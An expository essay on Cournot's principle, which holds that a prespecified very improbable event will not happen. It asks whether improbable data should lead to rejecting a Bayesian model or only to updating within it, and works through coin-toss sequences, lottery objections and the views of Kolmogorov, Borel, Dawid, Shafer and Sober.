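# Cournot's principle and whether improbable observations should prompt revision of a Bayesian model

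## What the principle says and how a Bayesian model learns

Cournot's principle is the rule that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen in a single trial. It connects probability theory with what actually happens. The mathematics of probability does not supply this rule, because a probability of one in a billion does not logically rule out the event happening today. Under the principle, if the event does happen, this counts against the model that made it so improbable.

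A Bayesian analyst starts with a set of hypotheses about how the data arise, distributes probability over them, and updates those probabilities as data come in. The procedure has no step for rejecting the whole set, however surprising the data are. If a Bayesian model gave the observed data a very low probability, is that a reason to change the model, or only to update within it?

### The principle and its two forms

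The principle is named after Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French mathematician and economist. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) explains why its supporters thought it fundamental. They held that a probability model has empirical content only if it rules something out, and that it rules out events by giving them small or zero probability. An equivalent statement of the principle is that an event with probability close to 1 will happen.

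The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet distinguished a strong form of the principle from a weak one. For example, the probability that ten dice all show six is about one in 60 million. According to the strong form, if someone names this event and then throws the dice once, it will not happen. The weak form predicts only that ten sixes will come up very rarely in repeated throws.

The weak and strong forms differ in what a single observation can prove. Ten sixes on the first throw are consistent with the weak form, since rare events have to happen at some point, but they contradict the strong form. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, point out that anyone who holds the strong form already has a theory of statistical testing, because if probabilities mean that such events do not happen, rejecting a hypothesis when one does requires no extra principle.

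Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician whose 1933 book gave probability its modern axioms, adopted the strong form as Principle B. If the probability of A is very small, he wrote, "one can be practically certain that the event A will not occur" when the experiment is carried out just once. This wording doesn't require A to be chosen beforehand, but Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, reads that requirement as implicit. Kolmogorov supports this reading when he remarks that two practically certain statements are practically certain together, though slightly less so, but that one can conclude nothing about a very large number of them all holding at once. For example, each ticket in a lottery may be practically certain to lose, yet one ticket wins.

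Kolmogorov also had a Principle A, which is that over many repetitions, the share of trials in which an event happens will be close to the event's probability. Most of his predecessors thought they could derive this from Principle B. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that its observed frequency differs from p by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²). For ten million tosses of a fair coin and a margin of 0.01, this chance is at most 1 in 4,000. If we treat the ten million tosses as a single trial and a larger deviation as the improbable event, Principle B predicts that the share of heads will lie between 0.49 and 0.51. This turns a principle about one event on one occasion into a prediction about frequencies, provided that the tosses really are independent.

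Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, turns the principle into a test of whether a probability distribution governs an experiment. A distribution passes if, for some threshold below 1, every event with a probability above the threshold is practically certain, and if the same holds for any number of repetitions of the experiment. Galvan proves that at most one distribution can pass. If two distributions passed but assigned different probabilities to an event, then in a long enough series of repetitions the event's frequency would be practically certain to settle near each of the two probabilities, which is impossible.

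This leaves open how small the probability must be and what exactly "in advance" requires. In *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, Gurevich and Passmore (2011) leave the threshold to each field of application and require only that someone specify the event independently of the outcome, not necessarily before it. They compare two results of tossing a fair coin 41 times. One is a jumble of heads and tails; in the other, every toss but the last comes up heads. Both have probability 2⁻⁴¹, but only the second would make anyone suspect cheating, which they attribute to its short description. A description that short could have been written down before the tossing, so it doesn't depend on having seen the result. In what follows, a "prespecified event" is one that somebody described before the outcome was known, or at least independently of it.

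### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian model has two ingredients. The prior is a probability distribution over the hypotheses, fixed before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data. Multiply the two for every hypothesis, add up the products, and the sum is the probability of the data under the model as a whole:

P(data) = P(H₁) × P(data | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(data | H₂) + …

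Here the bar means "given". Calculating this for every possible data set, before seeing any, yields the prior predictive distribution. This distribution is the model's forecast, and one uses it to check whether the observed data were improbable.

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability of each hypothesis, meaning its probability once the data are in:

P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) / P(data)

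*Introduction to Prediction*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an example in which the unknown quantity is the share of students in certain statistics classes who treat the word "data" as singular. The prior allows five values for this share. Suppose that one student, picked at random, treats "data" as singular.

| Share preferring the singular | Prior | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
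|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.0202 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1011 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.2830 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.441 | 0.5943 |
| Total | 1 | 0.742 | 1 (before rounding) |

The prior predictive probability of this answer was 0.742, so it was unsurprising. Belief moves slightly toward the higher shares. The last column again adds up to 1 because each product is divided by P(data), the sum of the products.

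If instead 100 students answer and none prefers the singular, every hypothesis in the table makes that result very improbable. The best of them, a share of 0.1, gives it a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the model as a whole gives it less than one in three million. The five posterior probabilities still add up to 1, and almost all of the probability goes to the share of 0.1. An analyst who looks only at the posterior will be almost certain that a tenth of the students prefer the singular, even though none of the 100 who answered did. The obvious explanations are that the true share is nearer zero or that someone has misread the answers, but updating cannot give either one any probability because neither was among the five hypotheses.

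So updating can rank the stated hypotheses and drive the probability of any one of them close to zero, but it cannot reject them all. According to Gelman and Shalizi (2010) in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the beliefs of an agent who learns only by updating stay within the range of possibilities that the prior allowed. More data do not remove this limit. When the truth lies outside that range, they explain, updating will under fairly general conditions concentrate belief on the stated hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by likelihood. Those hypotheses may still be badly wrong about what the scientist wanted to know.

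The joint probability of a hypothesis and the data is the product of a predictive factor, P(data), and a posterior factor, P(H | data). The predictive factor measures how improbable the data were, but Bayes' theorem divides by it for every hypothesis, so it cancels out of any comparison between the stated hypotheses. The statistician George Box built an account of scientific method on this split in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), using the predictive factor to criticise a model and the posterior factor to estimate the quantities inside it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the predictive factor should have a separate use.

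### Two sequences of coin tosses

A single example will serve for the rest of the discussion. Someone tosses a coin 100 times. The Bayesian model treats the tosses as independent, each with the same unknown chance of heads, θ, and the prior for θ is uniform, so that all values between 0 and 1 are equally credible at the start. Consider two possible results:

- Sequence A is 50 heads followed by 50 tails. The coin changes face once.
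- Sequence B also has 50 heads and 50 tails, but mixed up, so that the coin changes face 50 times.

To find the prior predictive probability of either, we can start with the number of heads. Under a uniform prior, every count from 0 to 100 is equally probable. *Priors*, a page of course notes, derives the same result by calculus for ten tosses, where each count has probability 1/11. We can also show it without calculus by imagining 101 points dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. The position of the first point is θ, and each of the other 100 counts as heads if it falls to the left of the first. The first point is equally likely to hold any place in the order from left to right, so the number of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

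Fifty heads therefore has probability 1/101. There are C(100,50) ways to arrange 50 heads among 100 tosses, about 1.01 × 10²⁹, and because the model treats the tosses as independent with a constant θ, all these arrangements are equally probable. Sequence A and sequence B each have probability

1 / (101 × C(100,50)) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻³²

The posterior is also the same for both sequences. A uniform prior is the Beta(1,1) distribution, and updating on coin tosses adds the number of heads to the first parameter and the number of tails to the second. The order of the tosses has no effect, so both sequences lead to Beta(51,51), which is centred on one half and has most of its mass between 0.4 and 0.6. After either sequence, the updated model gives heads a probability of exactly one half on the next toss. Yet sequence A ended with 50 tails in a row, and hardly anyone who had watched it would take an even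 bet on heads.

Only A looks wrong, and its raw probability cannot be the reason, since B has the same one. Raw probability is a poor guide to suspicion here. A hundred heads in a row has probability 1/101 under this model, because the prior allows for a coin that nearly always lands heads, while A and B belong to the least probable class of sequences. A very improbable sequence is also the normal result, since the tosses have a 95/101 (94 per cent) chance of producing one whose own probability is below one in a million, which the French mathematician Émile Borel considered negligible on the human scale.

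A stands out because it belongs to a very rare kind of sequence. Of the roughly 10²⁹ arrangements of 50 heads and 50 tails, only A and its mirror image switch between heads and tails exactly once. About 8 per cent switch exactly 50 times, which is also the average number of switches. Far more sequences resemble B than resemble A. No value of θ fixes the model, since even the most favourable one, one half, gives A a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The problem is the assumption of independence. Every hypothesis in the model shares that assumption, so updating on θ never calls it into question.

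Milder versions of A are easy to find. Nalborczyk's *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* analyses 90 appointments for a psychology study, 55 of which the participants kept. Starting from a Beta(2,2) prior, the model gives a Beta(57,37) posterior for the attendance rate, with a mean of about 0.61. But the record switches between presence and absence only 28 times, while data simulated from the fitted model switch about 42 times on average. Attendance seems to have depended on the time of day, which a posterior for a single fixed rate cannot represent.

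Noticing afterward that A is peculiar is not quite the same as having predicted it. If somebody had written out B toss by toss beforehand, B would count against the model as much as A does, and most people would suspect a trick. Without such a prediction, the argument that A counts against the model rests on the idea that anyone might have come up with the description "all heads, then all tails" without seeing the result.

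Followers of Cournot's principle reject the model after sequence A if someone specified A's pattern in advance, or at least independently of the tosses. Those who rely on updating alone keep Beta(51,51) until someone proposes a rival model that gave A a higher probability. This is in the spirit of the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who held, as quoted in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (French, 2026), that the uncertainty of a hypothesis is its probability and not a significance level. Statisticians who practise model checking compare A with the data the model leads them to expect. Some of them, such as Bailey and Box (1980) in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, consider the posterior appropriate only after such a comparison has failed to discredit the model. Those who test by betting, as Shafer recommended in *ERCIM News* in 2026, ask how much money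 someone would have made by betting against the model's probabilities, toss by toss, with a fixed stake and no knowledge of the upcoming outcomes.

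## The case for rejecting a model when a prespecified improbable event happens

The idea that people may treat very small probabilities as impossibilities is about as old as the mathematical theory of probability. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli stated an early version in *Ars Conjectandi*, published posthumously in 1713. He called something "morally certain" if its probability falls imperceptibly short of complete certainty. He argued that people can rarely be completely certain, so they must, by necessity and custom, accept moral certainty instead. In a passage that Gurevich and Passmore quote, he asked for magistrates to decide whether a probability of 99/100 was enough or whether 999/1000 was required.

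Bernoulli proved that over enough independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably lie close to the event's probability. He needed to treat "very probably" as "certainly" to estimate an unknown probability from an observed frequency.

### Why supporters thought probability needed the principle

Eighteenth-century writers disagreed about how probable an event must be to count as morally certain. The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 9,999 in 10,000 and kept the stronger term "physical certainty" for things like the sunrise. In 1843, Cournot called events physically impossible if they are mathematically possible but have a vanishingly small probability. He gave the example of a heavy cone standing on its tip, and included long series of trials whose frequencies stray far from the probabilities. He claimed that "only this remark gives substance" to the mathematical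 theory. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history by Shafer and Vovk, he seems to have been the first to make that claim explicitly.

The claim goes well beyond Bernoulli's practical advice, and a coin illustrates the reasoning behind it. A model that gives heads a probability of one half does not exclude any sequence of tosses, including a million heads in a row. For a million tosses, it implies only that the share of heads is very probably near one half, and that probability is no easier to compare with the world than the probability for a single toss. Deriving further probabilities leaves the same problem, so at some point we need a rule that takes us from "very probable" to "will happen".

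The French mathematician Paul Lévy gave the clearest version of this argument in 1925. His teacher Jacques Hadamard had based probability on two notions, equally likely cases and the very unlikely event. Lévy held that equally likely cases are enough for the mathematics, but that reasoning from them alone gives only subjective probabilities. The notion of a very unlikely event gives the results practical significance. Combined with Bernoulli's theorem, it makes an event's probability a physical constant that we can measure approximately by counting, much as we measure a length or a weight approximately by other methods.

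Borel, who came to call the principle "the only law of chance", tried to settle how small is small enough:

| Scale | Negligible probability |
|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁶ |
| Terrestrial | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Cosmic | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

Sequence A, 50 heads followed by 50 tails, has a probability of about 10⁻³¹ under the Bayesian model. If someone had named the sequence in advance, Borel would have considered that probability negligible on Earth but not in the universe as a whole. He admitted that the boundaries were imprecise. He had no doubt that a typist who knows no German will never produce the works of Goethe by hitting keys at random, but he saw many intermediate cases between that and merely surprising events.

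Shafer points out that for Borel and Lévy, probabilities begin as subjective and become objective when they get close enough to zero or one. If only these extreme probabilities are tested against the facts, it doesn't matter whether the model began as a description of a mechanism or of somebody's opinions. A Bayesian model's prior predictive distribution also assigns extreme probabilities, so a follower of Cournot's principle can reject the model when a prespecified event with probability near zero happens.

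### Deriving frequencies from a single improbable event

By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an event's frequency in n independent trials differs from its probability by ε or more is at most 1/(4nε²). We can combine this bound with Cournot's principle to predict frequencies.

Suppose an event has probability p on each of n independent trials and happens m times. The frequency m/n has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n) because p(1 − p) is never larger than 1/4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity lies at least ε from its mean is at most its variance divided by ε². The chance that m/n differs from p by at least ε is therefore at most 1/(4nε²).

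The bound is 1/40 for a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 tosses, and 1/400 for a margin of 0.01 and a million tosses. With Chebyshev's inequality, lowering the bound to Borel's one in a million at a margin of 0.01 takes 2.5 billion tosses. A sharper bound, 2·exp(−2nε²), which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, needs only about 73,000 tosses for the same guarantee.

If we then apply the principle once, to the whole run, we conclude that the share of heads in these 73,000 tosses will be within 0.01 of p.

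*Generalization of the Born rule* (2008), a paper on quantum theory, objects to directly adopting the conclusion that frequencies approach probabilities in a long series as a rule, because the rule doesn't specify how long the series must be. A limit theorem doesn't either. One needs Chebyshev's inequality to calculate the length and Cournot's principle to turn the calculation into a prediction.

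The weak form of the principle says that improbable events happen rarely, so it supports weaker conclusions than the strong form. The Italian mathematician Guido Castelnuovo built his 1919 textbook on a rule of this kind, which implies only that the frequency will *usually* be close to the probability. Anyone who estimates a probability from one set of records also assumes that this set is not an exception. Kolmogorov thought this assumption was reasonable only if there was some reason to believe that the case at hand "is a regular one".

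The derivation also depends on two assumptions that Vovk separates. The n trials together must count as an experiment to which the principle applies, and the probabilities for that combined experiment must be those of independent trials. Doubts about either assumption would explain why Kolmogorov kept his frequency principle alongside the single-trial one. Vovk finds it more convincing that Kolmogorov kept it because he wanted a way to measure probabilities in principle and a motivation for his axioms.

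The principle also applies to processes that can't be repeated. Shafer gives the example of the daily Dow Jones average from 1896 onward. We may want to model the whole series as random, but there is only one such series, so we can't interpret its probability as a frequency. We can still choose a property that the model makes very improbable and check whether the series has it.

Judging sequence A requires this wider use of the principle, because its 50 heads in 100 tosses exactly match the frequency that a fair coin should produce. The objection to the sequence is about the order of the tosses, and the principle applies as legitimately to events about order as to events about the share of heads.

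### Dawid's Borel criterion

A Bayesian could reply that the probabilities in the model express personal beliefs, not claims about coins. The British statistician Philip Dawid, himself a Bayesian, found this unsatisfactory. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), he tries to combine the ideas of Bruno de Finetti and Karl Popper, who are usually considered opponents. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, which people reveal by the bets they accept. Popper, a philosopher of science, held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation.

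Dawid's difficulty with a purely personal reading of probability is that one could test the fair-coin model without tossing the coin, by watching how the model's owner bets, which would test the owner's psychology. De Finetti's best-known theorem does not resolve this difficulty. It shows that someone who regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant must believe, with probability 1, that the share of heads will settle down to some limit, but it does not guarantee that the share will actually do so.

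Dawid connects the two with what he calls a Borel criterion. The analyst chooses in advance an event to which the theory gives probability 1, and regards the theory as falsified if the event does not happen. For the fair-coin model, one such event is that the share of heads tends to one half as the tosses go on forever. The criterion does not require physical probabilities to exist, and it works for models without repeated trials.

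Because these tests require an event of probability exactly 1, they cannot distinguish two models that agree on which events have probability 0, however much the models otherwise differ. For example, no Borel criterion can distinguish the ordinary fair-coin model from one in which each of the first 100 tosses has a 99 per cent chance of heads and every later toss is fair. Dawid considers this harmless because, with enough data, the predictions of two such models become essentially identical, which he calls Jeffreys's law. The limitation matters more to someone who has only 100 tosses. The Bayesian model of the running example gives every sequence of 100 tosses a positive probability, so no result, including sequence A, could falsify it. Dawid acknowledges in a footnote that a definitive test will typically require infinitely many observations.

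In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Vovk remarked to Dawid that a criterion about probability one, rather than probability close to one, seemed impractical. "It's completely unachievable," Dawid replied. "I really didn't mean probability one." He had chosen exactly one because it came with a nice theory, and he had not known at the time that there was also a good theory for probabilities close to one. Shafer noted that Cournot had similarly written of "infinitely small" probabilities in 1843, then explained in 1875 that he had only meant very small ones.

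The usable version of Dawid's criterion is therefore Cournot's principle with a threshold, which gives up strict falsification. With a threshold of one in a million, a correct model has up to one chance in a million of failing its test. Someone who tests a thousand correct models has at most one chance in a thousand of rejecting any of them. Rejection is then a decision with a small error rate, whereas Popper's original examples involved a contradiction between theory and observation.

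Vovk also asked what part the principle plays in Bayesian statistics. Dawid doubted that most Bayesians would recognise it, since in his view their only rule is that "all uncertainty is measured by probabilities". Vovk suggested that revising a model after seeing something unusual looks like an application of the principle. Dawid agreed, but called himself "a very untypical Bayesian" and said he would not describe this interest as Bayesian.

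### How far the principle can single out one model

Dawid's models could differ and still be impossible to tell apart. Galvan's theorem (2024, revised 2025) has the opposite conclusion, that at most one probability distribution can govern an experiment. The two results are compatible because Galvan assumes much more.

He treats practical certainty as an observable property of events. An event is practically certain if we first select it, then perform a long series of trials and find that its frequency is very close to 1. He grants that this measurement, like any other, can occasionally go wrong. He also assumes that two mutually exclusive events cannot both be practically certain, since their frequencies cannot both be close to 1. His test covers any number of repetitions, which he requires to be independent, so that their probabilities multiply.

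Suppose two distributions both govern a coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.6. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of heads in 10,000 tosses has at least a 99 per cent probability of falling between 0.45 and 0.55 under the first distribution, and between 0.55 and 0.65 under the second. With enough tosses, both probabilities exceed any threshold below 1. Both events would then be practically certain, but they cannot both happen, so the two distributions cannot both govern the coin.

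Galvan's argument relies mainly on independent repetitions, because any difference between two distributions recurs in every repetition and eventually shows up in the frequencies. Dawid's two models, by contrast, differ only in the first 100 tosses, so further tosses can't help distinguish them. Galvan calls the requirement that the condition hold for every number of repetitions an idealisation, and he leaves open whether some experiments have no governing distribution.

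The theorem has an awkward consequence for the Bayesian model. Suppose the coin is fair and someone repeats the series of 100 tosses many times with that same coin. The uniform prior gives a probability of 30/101, or about 30 per cent, to more than 70 heads in a series, but in practice this will almost never happen. The prior predictive distribution would describe the repeated experiment only if every series used a new coin, from a supply in which all values of θ were equally common. A prior predictive distribution for one coin is therefore a different kind of object from the distributions in Galvan's theorem, although the Bayesian was not necessarily wrong to be uncertain about θ. A follower of the principle who wants to test the Bayesian model is safer choosing an event that is improbable for every value of θ.

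### The lottery objection

The obvious objection is that improbable things do happen. The English logician John Venn considered it a common mistake to assume that "a very unlikely thing will not happen at all". The German philosopher Johannes von Kries argued that Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation of the frequency is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, and does not establish what will actually happen. Shafer thinks the disagreement between von Kries and Cournot is partly about words, since both would proceed as if the deviation would not occur.

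The objection is clearest in a lottery. If ten million tickets each have one chance in ten million of winning, the principle seems to imply that every ticket will lose, yet one wins. Likewise, every exact sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, yet one of them must occur. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, reports that many mathematicians and philosophers, perhaps most, now consider this objection decisive. He quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy" and wonder whether the great probabilists who repeated it were partly brushing off questions of interpretation.

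The objection succeeds against the unrestricted principle. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009), which applies the principle to quantum physics, makes the same point about a literal reading on which no event with probability below some threshold ever occurs. In a repeated trial, every individual history may fall below the threshold, so the rule would exclude everything that could happen.

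Prespecification removes this difficulty. A related paper, *The emergence of probabilities in anhomomorphic logic* (2009), gives the example of ten coin tosses. If we ask beforehand whether the tosses will alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, the answer is no, and if that sequence occurs anyway, we have falsified the theory. The sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, so the threshold has to be higher than that. Normally, the sequence that occurs is one nobody asked about beforehand, so it doesn't falsify the theory. Similarly, the fact that somebody wins a lottery is no evidence against a fair draw, but if a stranger names the winning ticket the day before, most people will look for an explanation other than chance.

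An opponent can still ask about each ticket in advance and collect ten million predictions of failure. Kolmogorov's remark about combining practical certainties applies here. If each of k statements has a probability of at most ε of being false, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − kε. For two statements and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is still very close to 1. For ten million tickets at one in ten million each, kε equals 1 and the bound is 0. A follower of the principle may therefore predict that a particular ticket will lose, or that ten particular tickets will, but not that all ten million will.

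The French royal lottery of the eighteenth century shows the same arithmetic. The organisers drew five numbers out of 90, so a player had a one in 43,949,268 chance of guessing all five. According to Shafer, the government ignored the possibility that anyone would do so. This was sound for a single player, but if a million people had guessed independently at each draw, the chance that somebody succeeded would have been about 2 per cent per draw and about 90 per cent over a hundred draws.

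Shafer's solution is to distinguish forecasts from predictions. Every probability in a model is a forecast, but only high probabilities that are simple to state and derive should become predictions. People have limited time, and as he puts it, "We cannot make 5 billion predictions." His theory defines simplicity exactly, calling a high probability simple if a simple betting strategy against the event's failure establishes it.

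De Finetti had a different objection. At the 1949 conference where Fréchet coined the name "Cournot's principle", de Finetti deplored "the so-called principle of Cournot". He did not really dispute that one should act as if a very improbable event will not happen. He thought this followed from what a probability is, because giving an event a tiny probability just means being ready to act that way. He and Cournot would therefore have behaved alike before the event, but they would have disagreed about what to conclude if it happened. If the principle is a tautology about somebody's beliefs, its failure on one occasion refutes nothing, whereas for Cournot's followers such a failure is the only kind of observation that can count against a probability model.

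I find no knock-down argument on either side of this last point.

### Patterns that someone notices afterwards

In practice, people seldom specify in advance the events that later make them suspicious. Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, conducted the draws for the top line of the ballot for decades, and Democrats won 40 of 41 draws. If each draw gave them an even chance, the probability of at most one loss was 42/2⁴¹, or about one in 52 billion. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure but ordered none, and Caputo was not punished.

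To handle such cases, Gurevich and Passmore propose that the analyst set out the possible outcomes and the relevant background, translate both into a small formal vocabulary, and look for an event that is improbable under the model and has a short definition in that vocabulary. If the actual outcome belongs to this event, the analyst has grounds to reject the model. In their main example, the wife of a state lottery's president wins the main prize with three tickets out of ten million. They choose the broader event that the winner is a close relative or friend of the president. If 20 such people held three tickets each, the probability would rise from 3 in 10 million to 6 in a million, which Borel would no longer have called negligible.

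The method's weak point is its vocabulary. The standard measure of descriptive simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. Gurevich and Passmore reject it for this purpose because nobody can compute it in general, and because it ignores facts such as who is married to whom. But if a vocabulary chosen by hand contains a name for every ticket holder, "Donna wins" is as short as the same statement about any stranger, and the lottery objection applies again. They therefore ask for a frugal vocabulary, ideally drawn up by someone who doesn't know the outcome. Where everyone already knows it, the analyst has to imagine not knowing it, which is hard to do honestly.

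A short description helps because there can't be many of them. Suppose that an analyst would have found any one of k patterns suspicious, and that each has a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one turns up is then:

| Patterns the analyst would have noticed | Upper limit | If the patterns are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
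| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |

If the pattern is specified in advance, k is 1. Otherwise, k is the number of patterns that someone would have found striking, and simplicity can replace prespecification only to the extent that it keeps k small. Caputo's record remains improbable even if k is large. The chance of seeing at least one of 50,000 patterns, each as improbable as his, would have been less than one in a million. Counting draws held elsewhere also increases k, but even among 3,000 counties with similar draws, the probability of such a record would have been below one in ten million.

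When a pattern is less extreme, far fewer alternative patterns are enough to make the evidence weak. The attendance record from the psychology study had 28 switches between presence and absence. If the appointments were independent, the probability of so few switches would be roughly one in 1,400, by the usual normal approximation. That would be respectable evidence against independence if the analyst had decided beforehand to count switches. But an analyst who would have been equally struck by any of 14 such patterns, perhaps including a long streak or a difference between the first half and the second, has up to a 1 per cent chance of finding at least one in independent data.

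Collecting new data avoids the counting. In another of Gurevich and Passmore's examples, Alice keeps meeting her former boyfriend Chris in restaurants and believes that he is stalking her. They used to live together and may simply like the same places, so the past meetings prove little. On each of the next ten nights, she and her partner pick a different restaurant at random from at least 100 nearby. If Chris is not following them, he has at most a one in a hundred chance of being at the right restaurant on any night, and the probability of two or more meetings is at most 0.43 per cent. He appears five times. Alice had identified the pattern from the earlier meetings, but she tested it only on later nights.

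### Naming "at most two runs" before and after the tosses

Sequence A consists of two runs, or unbroken stretches of the same face. Suppose someone had named the event "at most two runs" before the tosses. For a coin known to be fair, this would have been an excellent choice, because only 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences have one or two runs, a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸.

Under the Bayesian model, however, the event "at most two runs" has a probability of about 2 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the two sequences with a single run, 100 heads and 100 tails, each of which has probability 1/101 under the uniform prior. Gurevich and Passmore's version of the principle requires the event to be improbable under every distribution that the hypothesis allows. This event fails that requirement, because a coin that always lands heads makes it certain. Two per cent is also far above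 Borel's thresholds, so a careful follower of Cournot who had specified only this event could not reject the model after seeing A.

The event needs to exclude sequences that a lopsided coin would readily produce. Suppose the announced event is "at most two runs, with at least ten heads and at least ten tails". Its prior predictive probability is now about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, and its probability stays below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for every value of θ, so the event is improbable under any prior. Sequence A falls within this event, so whoever announced the event can reject the model for every value of θ.

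If nobody specified an event before the tosses, we have to count the events that could have been described as briefly as A. "Fifty heads then fifty tails" has five words, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives at most 10¹⁵ five-word strings. Even if every string described an event as improbable as A, which has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, the chance that any of these events would happen is at most about 10⁻¹⁶. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the limit is 10⁻¹¹. The verdict on A is therefore the same whether it was specified before or after the tosses, and it doesn't depend on the details of the count.

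The same calculation gives no reason to reject the model after observing sequence B. Specifying B generally requires listing its tosses, and a description of that length can pick out any of the 10²⁹ arrangements of 50 heads and 50 tails. Together these arrangements have a probability of 1/101, and adding the other sequences of 100 tosses brings the total to 1. B would be as suspicious as A if it matched something with a short description, such as the first 100 binary digits of a famous constant, even though it looks thoroughly mixed and an analyst who only counted runs would miss the match.

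## The case for relying on Bayesian updating alone

Many Bayesians object to rejecting a model merely because it made the data improbable. In their view, data count against a hypothesis only to the extent that some other hypothesis made them more probable. Sequence A, 50 heads followed by 50 tails, is then a reason to reject the assumption that the tosses are independent only because we can describe another kind of tossing that would make the sequence much more probable.

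### Why improbable data need not count against a hypothesis

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that modus tollens becomes invalid when it is weakened to a probabilistic form. In modus tollens, we reason that if H is true, E will not happen; E happened; so H is false. In the weakened form, we reason that if H is true, E probably won't happen; E happened; so H is probably false. But suppose we draw the seven of hearts from a pack of cards. The probability of drawing it at random from a normal pack is only 1/52, yet drawing it doesn't make it improbable that the pack was normal and the draw random.

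Requiring a smaller probability before revising the model doesn't repair the argument, because the exact result of any long series of tosses or spins is extremely improbable. Sober argues more generally that a theory that makes enough independent, slightly uncertain predictions gives a tiny probability to all of them coming true.

A follower of Cournot's principle can reply that nobody named the card or the exact series in advance, but this reply fails for an example that Sober takes from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns, one with 2 per cent white balls and the other with 0.0001 per cent. The owner draws a white ball from it. This was improbable if the valet brought the 2 per cent urn, but 20,000 times less probable if he brought the other. If both urns were equally likely at the start, the probability of the 2 per cent urn rises from 50 to 99.995 per cent.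 An improbable event can therefore raise the probability of a hypothesis under which it was improbable.

Two per cent is far above Borel's thresholds, but we can change the shares of white balls to one in ten million and one in ten billion. If a white ball is drawn, someone who had named "white" in advance and applied Cournot's principle would reject both hypotheses about which urn it came from, although one of them is true. Updating favours the urn with more white balls by 1,000 to 1.

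In real life, anyone who drew that white ball would start to doubt that there were only two urns. Updating can accommodate this doubt if the analyst gave it some probability beforehand. Suppose the analyst had allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the valet would bring a third urn, in which half the balls are white. After the white ball, the probability of the third urn is about 91 per cent. In Royall's original version, with its 2 per cent urn, it would be only 0.005 per cent. This may explain why extremely improbable events seem to refute a model by themselves. For almost any model, some alternative, such as fraud or a misreading, has a prior probability that is small but much larger than the probability of the event under the model. If nobody has thought of a third urn, though, updating will not reveal the possibility, and this is the hardest case for relying on it alone.

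The weakened modus tollens can also fail when a rival hypothesis explains the data much better. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. A positive result has a probability of 1 per cent for a healthy person and 99 per cent for a sick one. Even so, about 99 per cent of those who test positive are healthy, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. The philosopher Colin Howson, who wrote a well-known defence of Bayesian reasoning with Peter Urbach, accused classical significance testing of ignoring how probable a hypothesis was before the data were seen.

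The biologist Richard Dawkins also proposed a threshold. He would reject any theory of the origin of life that gives life on Earth a probability below one in 100 billion billion, roughly the number of suitable planets in the universe. Sober replies that we can at most infer the average probability of life on a suitable planet from the share of planets with life, and Earth's own chances may have been below average.

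### Evidence as a comparison

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised significance tests, described their logic as a choice between two possibilities: either something exceptionally rare has happened or the theory is false. Sober agrees that one of these must be true, but denies that this amounts to evidence against the theory. We can see what is missing by rearranging Bayes' theorem:

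P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E)

An observation E reduces the probability of a hypothesis H to a tenth of what it was only if P(E | H) is a tenth of P(E). P(E) is a weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give E, so it can be larger than P(E | H) only if some rival gives E a higher probability than H does.

The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* gives this as the correct probabilistic version of modus tollens, and adds that much of Fisher's practice conforms to it. In Fisher's best-known example, a woman claims she can taste whether the tea or the milk went into a cup first, and is asked to sort eight cups, four of each kind. If she were guessing, she would have a 1/70 chance of sorting them all correctly. A perfect score is impressive because it would be much more probable if her claim were true. Any particular wrong sorting is just as improbable under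 guessing, but nobody would take it as a sign of skill.

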